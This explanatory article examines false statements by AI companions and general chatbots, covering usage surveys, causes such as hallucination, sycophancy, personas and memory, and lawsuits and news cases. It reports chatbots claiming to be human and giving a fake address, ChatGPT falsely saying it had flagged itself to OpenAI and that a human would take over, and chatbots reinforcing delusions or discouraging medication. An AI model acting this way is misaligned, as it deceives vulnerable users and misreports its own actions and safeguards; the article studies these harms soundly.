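# False statements by AI companions and emotionally trusted chatbots

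## What are AI companions, and why do they say things that are not true?

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for this purpose and offer characters with a name and a personality. Many more people turn to a general-purpose assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they may have first opened for a task like rewriting an email. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), concludes that the distinction between the two kinds of product has little meaning for policy, because both share the technology and design features that create the risks.

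Both kinds of chatbot also make false statements, meaning untrue statements presented as true. Some are errors, while others are inventions, flattery, or results of how a company designed the product. The term implies nothing about intent. Lying requires knowing that a statement is untrue and intending to deceive, and philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a language model can do this.

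### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, before a four-week trial of chatbots. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI accounted for 68% and companionship products for 5% (presumably shares of that third, although the paper's main text does not give the base). In a survey of 2,000 adults, which the Oxford Internet Institute describes in *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, the share was 31%, but only among people who already used language models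 regularly.

American figures look lower. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots for any purpose. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that only 10% had ever used one for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five sought emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

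By contrast, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of adult internet users in the US as companion users, including anyone who used a language model to amuse themselves, by far the most common of the social uses. Only 20% of these users (roughly 5% of adult internet users) had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 32% (roughly 9%) had used one to discuss their feelings. The shares of adult internet users are close to the Pew Research Center figures, so the two surveys probably measure much the same behaviour under different labels. Companion users in the Elon survey also preferred general assistants, as 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

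Younger people report more of this use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

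In the Elon University group, 31% of users considered their chatbot a friend, 53% did not, and most of the rest chose "more complicated than that". After a conversation, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better, while 16% said they felt worse. These are users' own impressions from a single survey with no comparison group, so they cannot show how the same people would have felt after calling a friend.

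### How a language model produces a reply

A chatbot's replies come from a large language model, a program that captures statistical patterns in an enormous body of text. Developers build it in two stages. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in books, websites and other writing, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. During post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected examples. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score sample replies and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people liked.

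Once the model is in use, each reply takes several steps:

1. The app assembles one long text. It usually begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that may give the chatbot a name and a character. Any stored notes about the user follow, then the conversation so far and the new message.
2. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. The model calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.
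4. The software picks one token, usually from among the more probable ones, and adds it to the text.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. If *c* is the assembled text and the reply consists of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, then

P(reply | *c*) = P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × P(*t*₃ | *c*, *t*₁, *t*₂) × …

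This formula does not measure whether a sentence is true. True sentences often score well, because much of the training text is accurate and developers reward accuracy in post-training, but a false sentence that fits the context can score just as well. Newer systems add partial safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe models that write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, with large gains in mathematics, science and software engineering, and many chatbots can search the web. These additions give the model better information to work from, but the same loop still produces the final wording. Because the loop involves chance, even developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given message, as JCOTS points out.

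### Four routes to a false reply

The most familiar cause of false statements is missing knowledge. A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model produces without support in fact or in its sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations partly to statistics. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out if the date appeared once or never in its training data. They also blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know", which favours models that guess. Readers get little warning, because chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not the content is accurate, as Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) note in *Technological folie à deux*, a review of chatbots and mental health.

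Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It differs from hallucination in that the model may be able to give the right answer to a neutral question. Dohnány and colleagues trace it to the people who score replies in post-training. People prefer information that supports their beliefs and conclusions that comfort them, so they give validating replies high scores, and training passes this preference on to the model. The scores were meant to represent a much larger set of values, including accuracy and the user's long-term wellbeing, but the model is fitted only to the scores. As a result, a chatbot may abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Training a model to sound warmer may add to the problem. In the Elon University group, 35% said that their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much.

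Personas lead to another kind of falsehood. Suppose a system prompt describes a 27-year-old nurse named Maya, and the user asks how her weekend was. The reply that best fits the character describes a weekend, perhaps with a late shift and a walk with a friend. Language models are good at such role-play, and the more closely a model keeps to the character, the more biography it has to make up. General assistants can make similar claims without an assigned character. Kirk and colleagues count claims of lived experience and simulated emotion among the signs of relationship-seeking, meaning model behaviour that builds a bond with the user. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on a ten-point scale of such behaviour, and the scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. Because a language model did the scoring, the size of the rise should be treated with some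 caution, but the direction was clear.

Memory is the fourth route, and it matters more for a companion than for a search tool because people expect friends to remember. A language model can use only what the app places in the assembled text, which has a maximum length, so apps drop old messages or compress them into notes. In the system Kirk and colleagues built for their trial, a second model summarized each conversation, recording the user's facts, preferences and emotions, the advice the chatbot had given and any details it had supplied about its own identity. Weekly summaries then condensed the daily ones, and the software added the result to the system prompt. Each round of compression can lose a detail or attach it to the wrong person. It can also preserve something the chatbot made up, such as a life story, which the chatbot then treats as fact in later conversations.

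These causes often act together. A user might ask whether the chatbot remembers the story about their brother's wedding. If its notes don't mention a wedding, the accurate reply is that it has no record of the story. But agreement pleases the user, and an old friend would remember, so the chatbot may be more likely to reply with a fond recollection of an event that nobody ever described.

### Why people respond socially to machines

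People were confiding in chatbots long before any chatbot could hold a real conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist using simple rules. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, broke the sentence into parts and rearranged them into a question, changing "my" to "your". If the user mentioned "my mother", ELIZA might ask to hear more about the family. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly ask about a subject while knowing almost nothing about it.

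People's reactions to ELIZA disturbed its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after only a few exchanges with it. ELIZA had little opportunity to mislead her about the world because it mostly asked questions. People also readily confide in modern AI companions, which have more opportunity to mislead them because they answer questions too.

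Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested such observations in experiments. In *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), Nass, Steuer and Tauber had people take a lesson from a computer and then rate its performance, either on the same computer or on a different one. People gave kinder ratings when the computer that had taught them also asked for the rating, much as they soften criticism of someone who is present. The participants were experienced computer users and did not mistake the machine for a person. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) argues that a few social cues, such as words and turn-taking, prompt people to apply, by habit and without thinking, the rules they learned for dealing with one another. In *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), Moon found that people told a computer more intimate things about themselves if it first "disclosed" something about itself,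 such as that users rarely needed its full processing speed.

The effect may not be permanent. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment and did not find the effect. She suggested that people respond this way mainly to technology that is still new to them, as desktop computers no longer are. We don't yet know whether the effect will also fade for chatbots, which have many more human-like cues than a 1994 tutoring program did, including a voice, stated feelings and a name.

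### From a false statement to harm

A chatbot's false statement usually does damage only if the user believes it and acts on it, and nobody corrects the mistake in time. If a companion assures a user that their chest pain is only anxiety, the user may doubt the reply, or believe it and see a doctor anyway. A sister may also hear about the pain that evening and drive them to hospital. Serious harm becomes likely only if none of these things happens.

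Intimacy could affect each of the four steps in this chain, and the effects would multiply. If it made each step 20% more likely, harm would become about twice as likely (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07). These figures are only an illustration, but they show why small effects in separate experiments may matter together. They also show why a large effect on one step may lead to no harm if another step does not occur. Some harm can happen without every step. For example, a user who believes that a companion loves them can suffer when the company withdraws the product, even if they never acted on the belief.

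The second link depends on trust, a user's belief that a system is accurate and well-meaning. In the Elon University group, 46% trusted the information and advice they got from AI completely or a lot. Affection could raise that trust, but Dohnány and colleagues say there is limited direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people easier to persuade. One study they cite found that perceived intelligence predicted changes of belief better than perceived consciousness did.

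Trust becomes reliance when the user acts on what a system says, and overreliance when the system is wrong. Trust and reliance don't always occur together. A person may trust a chatbot but never need its advice, or doubt it but follow its advice at two in the morning because nobody else is awake.

Emotional dependence means needing a system for comfort or company so much that losing it causes distress or using it displaces other support. Missing a chatbot a little does not count. Dependence could make false beliefs less likely to be corrected, since corrections often come from other people. In the survey that Gault describes, 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most have someone who could correct them. But friends can correct only what they hear about, and 39% of the Elon University group had told AI things that they would not tell other people. In the same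 group, 6% said that their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with others.

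## What false statements have companions made, and when is role-play one of them?

An AI companion can make false statements about the outside world, about itself, about the user or about the future. A statement's subject largely determines how a user could find out that it is false.

| Subject | Example | How a user could check |
|---|---|---|
| The outside world | The user's formula is a great discovery | Ask an expert or find an independent source |
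| The system itself | The chatbot is human, or has reported an emergency | Ask the company, which knows how the system works |
| The user | The user has a psychological disorder | See a doctor |
| Future events | A soulmate will be at the beach on Sunday | Usually, wait |

Most documented cases come from news reports and lawsuits, and the strength of the evidence varies. A chat transcript can show what a chatbot said, but showing that the statement was false requires other evidence, such as the company's confirmation that a feature does not exist. Showing that the statement caused what the user did next is much harder. A complaint filed in court gives only one side's account.

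### The outside world

In 2025, ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. It also led him to believe that the technology the world runs on was in imminent danger and that everything depended on what he did next. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the exchange lasted 300 hours.

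Brooks had no history of mental illness. Few people can check new mathematics themselves, and ChatGPT kept agreeing with him. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, identified this agreement as sycophancy. He was paranoid for about three weeks before Google's Gemini chatbot helped him see that the story was untrue. The experience left him worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. The transcript survives, so there is little doubt about what ChatGPT wrote.

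Companies do not always require their chatbots to be accurate about the world. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, which included as an example of an acceptable reply that healing quartz crystals are a typical treatment for late-stage colon cancer. The rulebook acknowledged that this was wrong but allowed it because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". A Meta spokesman confirmed that the document was authentic. The reply was an example for staff, so it does not show that any user received such advice. Meta's chats also open with a warning about inaccuracy.

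### The system itself: being human

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey whose friends called him Bue, met "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger. Billie was a chatbot persona Meta had created, a variant of an earlier character based on the celebrity Kendall Jenner. According to Horwitz, the whole conversation was about a thousand words long and began when Bue typed the letter "T". The chatbot flirted with him, wrote that it had feelings for him and suggested meeting in person. Bue asked several times whether Billie was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where Billie lived, it gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

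Bue had several reasons to believe this. He had suffered a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, but a blue check mark appeared beside it, which Meta uses to indicate that a profile is authentic.

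On 25 March 2025 Bue set off for the train with a suitcase, although his wife and daughter had tried to stop him. He fell near a car park on the way, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, and there was no woman waiting in New York. Meta declined to comment on the death. Bue's daughter believes that he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) treats the link to his death as an allegation. The messages are a good explanation for the journey, as he had no other known reason to go, but a weaker one for the fall, since a man in his condition might have fallen on any evening walk.

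Four months later, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta personas were still suggesting meetings and assuring users that they were real.

Researchers can more easily measure how often chatbots admit to being AI than how often they claim to be human in everyday use. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 3,152 written or spoken examples of what people in 49 countries would say to find out whether they were talking to a machine. The researchers then put the direct questions among them to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a customer service agent or an AI companion. Text models clearly admitted to being AI in 8% to 92% of cases, and speech models in 10% to 57%. Among text models, the wording of the question explained 26% of the variation, and the choice of model explained 18%.

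A model could fail this test without claiming to be human, because evasive replies also counted as failures. In the main comparison, the system prompts gave no instructions about disclosing identity. When the researchers added a single instruction to hide it, even the best-performing models admitted to being AI less than 30% of the time. A company's system prompt can therefore affect disclosure more than its choice of model.

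### The system itself: credentials and confidentiality

Chatbots also claim qualifications they do not have. Samantha Cole reported in *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* (2025) that therapist characters made by Instagram users invented licence numbers when she asked for their credentials.

In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. They warn that such chatbots may falsely claim professional qualifications, but the false claim common to all five tests was about a therapist's duty of confidentiality. When asked, each character said the conversation was confidential, and one promised that anything the tester shared "stays just between you and me". In fact, the company's terms allow it to share users' data with third parties.

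A real user might believe such a promise because the character has a professional title and a real therapist would make the same promise. Two of the characters then supported the tester's plan to come off antidepressants and wrote a schedule for it, and one encouraged the tester to follow the chatbot instead of a doctor. No patient was harmed, because a researcher had invented the user in these tests, so the tests show what the characters will write but not how many real users would believe it. Character.AI's rules forbid users from creating characters that give medical advice.

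A model can also leave a false impression by omission. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) put the same questions about expertise to models with and without an assigned profession. Models without an assigned profession said they were AI in at least 99.8% of replies. That fell to 36.2% when a profession was assigned, ranging from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. A patient who hears about a neurosurgeon's expertise but isn't told that the speaker is an AI may believe they are talking to a human, even if each sentence is medically correct.

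### The system itself: feelings

Some chatbots claim to be conscious or to love their users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The model found claims or hints of sentience or emotion in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages, and in all but one of the logs. In one log, a chatbot told a user that it believed in them "with every ounce of my soul".

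These figures do not apply to ordinary users, because many of the participants came from a support group for people whom chatbots had harmed. The model's labels are also imperfect, matching the majority of human raters on 77.9% of the sample. Still, users and chatbots appear to encourage each other in the logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience within its next three messages.

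What a chatbot claims about itself also appears to depend on the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, one research assistant noted that GPT-4o claimed consciousness and told the user to "stay with me". Another noted that GPT-5 avoided such claims. Each note describes a single conversation, so we can't tell from them how often either model makes these claims.

### The system itself: things it has supposedly done

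When Brooks realized that ChatGPT had been encouraging his delusions, he told it to report itself to OpenAI. Futurism quotes his demand: "Prove to me you're self reporting." ChatGPT replied that it was passing the conversation on for review and that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session".

None of this was true. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher with four years at the company, studied the whole conversation. He believed that ChatGPT had no such ability, but found the messages so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added one. Nolan reports that the company confirmed it had not. ChatGPT's false report is one of the best-established false statements in any of these cases, because it appears in the transcript and OpenAI has confirmed that it was untrue.

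A false report of this kind is dangerous because a user who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. Brooks kept looking and wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, but according to Adler, their replies were mostly generic and included advice about personalization settings. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, according to Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs in related suits.

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, received a similar message. He died by suicide in July 2025, and his parents are suing OpenAI. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of his final chats, and excerpts from thousands more, for *You're not rushing. You're just ready*. Early that July, after Shamblin wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here". When he asked whether it could really do that, it said that it could not, and that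 the message appeared automatically when a conversation became very heavy.

That explanation may also have been false, since a chatbot can't reliably tell how the software around it works. If it was true, the false promise came from the product's design and not from the model. On the night Shamblin died, ChatGPT again promised that a human would take over. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT does not appear to offer this feature. Shamblin may not have believed it this time, because ChatGPT had already told him it was untrue. But a real crisis line could have helped him, and ChatGPT gave him the number that night only after about four and a half hours of conversation.

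The family also alleges that ChatGPT isolated Shamblin from them and encouraged his suicide. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and pointed to changes it made in October 2025 to help ChatGPT recognize distress. The suit has joined similar cases in a coordinated proceeding in California, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

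### The user

False statements about a user can be harder to dismiss than others because they give the user a new way to interpret their own feelings. In early November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, called Emma in the complaint, sued Google over her conversations with its Gemini chatbot. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by the family's lawyers, alleges that Gemini diagnosed her with a series of severe psychological disorders over several months. Emma used Gemini on a school-issued laptop, and her lawyers say she never sought it out, because Google's AI appeared in response to an ordinary search.

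The lawyers describe Emma as a previously happy student with no history of mental illness. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini. *Lawsuit Claims Student's Google AI Use Turned Into 'Life-Threatening Obsession'* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that Gemini convinced her that she was "afflicted by a battery of major psychological disorders" and that this led her to see suicide as her only escape. An alert from the school's monitoring software reached a former counsellor, who warned her parents, and her father intervened in time. Google said it was reviewing the claims and that its systems are designed to prevent harmful conversations and show crisis hotlines.

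The published extracts do not make clear what Gemini told her. In one message, Emma wrote that she was apparently "probably severely depressed" and probably met the criteria for hospital treatment. She might have been repeating a diagnosis from Gemini, or she might have matched herself to an accurate list of symptoms. The full logs could show which. It is also hard to call the diagnoses false, because if the conversations made her ill, as her parents allege, a diagnosis of depression that was wrong in January could have been right by March. A doctor who saw her only in March could not easily tell whether the chatbot had recognized an illness or helped to cause one.

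A chatbot can also tell a user that they have a special destiny. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man in Florida, died by suicide in 2025, and his father has sued Google. The complaint, summarized in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it. Gemini also allegedly convinced him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset, which would have discredited one of the people most likely to correct its other false statements.

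Google disputes the claim that Gemini left Gavalas's delusion unchecked. In Mekelburg, Metz and Arroyo's *Google Gemini accused of coaching user to suicide in new lawsuit*, a spokesperson says that Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. These accounts could both be true, because a chatbot can say it is AI in one message and return to the story in the next. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google has since said it trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs.

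### Future events

Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, was using ChatGPT to work on her scripts in the spring of 2025 when it told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes". It said that she was 42,000 years old and had known her soulmate in 87 previous lives. It then told her that the soulmate would be waiting on a bench at a nature reserve just before sunset on 27 April. Bond (2026) tells the story in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, using interviews and chat transcripts.

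When Small visited the reserve beforehand and found no bench, ChatGPT told her it had the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. On the evening of the meeting, she waited there until after dark while the chatbot told her to be patient. When she asked afterwards what had happened, ChatGPT dropped its "Solara" persona and apologized if it had led her to believe that something would happen in real life. It soon returned to the persona and told her that the soulmate had not been ready. Nobody came to a second appointment either, at a Los Angeles bookshop on 24 May at 3:14 p.m.

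At first Small thought the story was absurd. But she already believed in past lives, and the chatbot supplied many details and never backed down when she asked whether they were true. She was also spending more than ten hours a day with it and wanted the story to be true. After the second meeting she stopped believing it, worked through the experience with her therapist and became a moderator of an online support group. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that the soulmate was supposedly a woman named Aven, a fellow writer in Los Angeles.

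The transcripts Small shared with NPR contain the first appointment and the chatbot's admission after the second. Much of the rest depends on her memory, including her statement that she never asked for role-play. In the statement Bond quotes, OpenAI did not address her case directly but said its newer model was better at recognizing delusion and distress.

Nobody can show that a prediction is wrong on the day it is made, but Small's appointment also included a claim about the present, namely that the soulmate existed. The message about the bench included the words "That's where I'll be waiting", as if the soulmate had written it. Small had used ChatGPT for months to develop screenplays, so the model may have been continuing a love story, although she had not agreed to be a character in one.

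### Lying, indifference, error and pretence

Role-play matters in Small's account because the same messages would have been fiction if she had asked for a love story, and writing fiction isn't lying. Philosophers distinguish several ways of saying something untrue, and some fit chatbots better than others.

Billie's claim to be real was a lie only if the model believed it was not real and meant to mislead Bue. Neither the words alone nor a later confession can establish this. After the second failed meeting, ChatGPT wrote to Small about how it could "lie so convincingly". But a betrayed person expects to read such an apology, so a language model is likely to produce one whether or not it had any intention behind its earlier messages.

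A speaker who is mistaken believes what they say. The closest equivalent in a language model is a falsehood it learned from its training text and repeats to everyone who asks. Better training data or a web search can often correct this.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that a language model's false statements are bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term for statements made without caring whether they are true, unlike lies, which are meant to hide the truth. In their view, a language model is built to produce text that resembles human writing, whether or not it is true. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model's perception has gone wrong, when the same process produces its true and false sentences.

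The paper distinguishes "soft" bullshit, which involves only indifference to the truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. It confidently concludes that ChatGPT produces the soft form. Whether ChatGPT also produces the hard form depends on whether we can attribute intentions to it, or count its being designed to sound like a person as a kind of intention.

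The account fits Billie's address well, because any plausible address would have served the conversation equally well. It fits other replies less well. Developers reward accurate answers in post-training, and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models could often estimate how likely their answers were to be correct. A model that can do this is not wholly indifferent to the truth when it answers a medical question. It may still be indifferent when it plays a character, because the character's life has no facts to get right.

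In shared pretence, nobody presents the statement as true. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), the philosopher John Searle argued that novelists only pretend to make assertions. Writers and readers both understand conventions that suspend the usual rule that speakers commit to the truth of what they say, so a reader who knows these conventions does not end up with a false belief.

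Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, treat everything a chatbot writes as role-play. The character it plays may be honest, mistaken or deceitful without the model itself having any intentions. To find out why a reply is false, they suggest regenerating it many times. The answers will vary if the model is making them up and stay much the same if it has learned a falsehood. If it is playing a deceitful character, they will stay much the same in one conversation but change in another where the character has no reason to deceive.

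In principle, an investigator could test Billie in this way by asking for its address twenty times. Twenty different answers would suggest that the model was making them up. But this would test only the model. Shared pretence also depends on whether Bue understood that he was in a story, which repeated replies could not show.

### Is "I love you" a false statement?

Companions' claims to love their users are the hardest to classify, because nobody can check whether the feeling exists. Kuznia and colleagues describe an example from Shamblin's logs. In November 2023 he asked ChatGPT how it was going, and it replied that it was only a computer program and had no feelings. It later told him, "i love you, man. truly". Between the two messages, OpenAI had changed the model and Shamblin had begun talking to it in slang, as he would to a friend. Those changes are enough to explain the new reply without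 supposing that ChatGPT had acquired feelings.

This does not prove that a language model feels nothing. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers put the probability that the models of the time were conscious below 10%, but he took the possibility more seriously for their successors. The sentence "I love you" is poor evidence either way, because models learn it from human writing and would produce it in a romantic conversation whether or not they felt anything. Moore and colleagues count every such claim as a misrepresentation. This lets them label messages consistently, but it assumes an answer to the question that Chalmers leaves open.

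Someone who tells a friend that they love them also implies that they will remember the friend, act in the friend's interest and still be there next month, all of which people can check. In Shamblin's last conversation, ChatGPT told him, "Your story won't be forgotten. not by me." Whether ChatGPT could keep that promise depended on what the app stored. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model that the family blames, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

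When a companion presents "I love you" as a sincere statement, the claim about its feelings is unsupported, and the promises that come with it are often false. In a romance the user has requested, the same words are dialogue and need not mislead anyone, as long as the user continues to see them that way.

### "I am real", inside a game and outside it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a detective in 1940s Los Angeles and then types, "Are you real, or am I dreaming?" The detective can reply that he is real, because both the question and the answer belong to the story. If the user types the same words after asking which train to take to the detective's office, the question is probably about the actual world. The reply "I am real" is then false, even though the chatbot is still playing the detective.

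A chatbot cannot see the user's face, so it has to rely on what the user writes. Bue's messages contained plenty of evidence that he was serious, and an actor who heard the same things from a stranger would probably stop acting. He never asked for romantic role-play, he mentioned his stroke and his confusion, he asked for reassurance several times, and he wanted to know where Billie lived.

Some questions will remain ambiguous, and a truthful reply is safer whenever there is a reasonable chance that the user wants one. Leaving character unnecessarily spoils a scene, but that is less serious than staying in character when the question is sincere, because the user may act on the answer.

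Role-play is harder to judge when a user gradually stops treating it as a game. *RealityTest* uses the term "consensual immersion" for cases in which people knowingly use AI for companionship or role-play but their awareness that it is AI may fade. Only 7 of the 356 reports of uncertainty that the researchers gathered from a survey and Reddit concerned AI companions or therapy. The problem may be rare, but the reports could also miss users who have become convinced that their companion is a conscious being, because those users may no longer feel uncertain.

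*Google sued over killer AI claims*, in Insurance Business, reports that the complaint in the Gavalas case alleges Gemini adopted an immersive persona, referred to itself as Gavalas's wife and called him "my king". Over several weeks, it allegedly encouraged him to believe that it was fully sentient and that they would be reunited in another realm. If Gavalas first took this as a game and later as fact, Gemini's claim to be his wife went from fiction to a false statement even though the wording stayed the same. The magazine's account of the complaint doesn't make clear whether he ever took it as a game.

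### Can both sides leave?

Many users know they are talking to software. In Michigan Public's *I went on a date with my AI dream guy* (2025), a widow describes trying a Replika boyfriend, partly out of journalistic curiosity, after dating apps hadn't worked for her. She ended up crying over shrimp, according to the full headline. She knew her date was software, but the evening still affected her, much as a novel can make readers cry over a fictional character.

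A woman who goes by the name Ayrin fell in love with Leo, a persona in ChatGPT, and paid $200 a month for a premium account. Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* reports that she kept meaning to tell Leo about the events in her life, but there was more and more to tell, and eventually she stopped going back. By then she had feelings for a man she had met, who also had an AI partner.

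Such cases support the argument that adults can knowingly take part in a fiction and should be free to do so. They often choose the character, and reminding them in every message that it is software would tell them nothing new and ruin the experience. Most companion users in the Elon University survey did not consider their chatbot a friend, so many people evidently keep some distance from it. On this view, people who call role-play deception misunderstand what the user asked for.

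Pretence is only shared if both sides can leave it. When a child in a play fight shouts that they are really hurt, the others are supposed to stop. A user therefore needs a way to step outside the story and get a true answer, which requires the chatbot to recognize the attempt. A company that instructs its chatbot to conceal that it is an AI removes this option. The user can still close the app, but may see no reason to if they believe they are talking to a person.

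Small's experience shows that it may not be enough for a chatbot to leave the story once. ChatGPT gave her a true answer on the night of the first meeting, but it then resumed the persona and explained the failure away. Brooks's case is worse in one respect, because he had already stopped believing the story and was asking for help from outside the conversation when ChatGPT invented that help. ChatGPT's promise to Shamblin that a human would take over was also false. Role-play does not excuse false statements about safety features, because users need those features to be real to get out of the fiction.

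Unlike a doll or a novel, a chatbot answers questions, so its ability to step out of the fiction matters more. People happily pretend with dolls and novels, which can't do so. A reader who wonders whether Anna Karenina was a real person can look it up without the novel contradicting what they find. A chatbot can contradict the correct answer, and a lonely user late at night may have no one else to ask.

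A more serious objection is that "able to leave" is too strict a condition. Some users know that their companion is software and still cannot bring themselves to stop using it, as happens with some video games. If this made the fiction deceptive, almost any absorbing story could count as a lie. It seems better to treat deception and dependence as separate problems. Users who can get a true answer and understand it are not deceived about what the companion is, although they may still be emotionally dependent on it.

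A truthful answer to a direct question would have helped Bue and Small, who both asked repeatedly, but it would not help people who don't ask. In *RealityTest*, only 31% of responses asked directly whether the other party was a human or an AI. Direct questions were less common in the dating scenarios, probably because people did not want to offend a real match. Chatbots would also have to notice when a user plans to act on the story, for example by travelling to an address or stopping a medicine. Breaking character then would sometimes interrupt a user who only wanted the next scene, but it might have stopped Bue before he packed his suitcase.

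## Does making a model warmer make it less accurate?

People often soften the truth to be kind, such as by telling white lies to friends or not contradicting someone who is upset. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model trained to sound kinder might pick up this habit too. The question matters for AI companions because their makers want them to be warm, meaning that people see them as friendly and well-meaning from their wording.

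The main evidence is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study published in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers trained five models to reply more warmly, and all five then made more mistakes. In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attributed the decline to a mismatch between the training data and the tests rather than to warmth, though their own results support only part of this criticism.

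### How the researchers made the models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues began with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They filtered out offensive material, sorted the rest into six types, such as factual questions, creative writing and requests for advice, and drew equal numbers from each, for a total of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 ChatGPT replies. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound like a close and supportive friend without changing the facts, and checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

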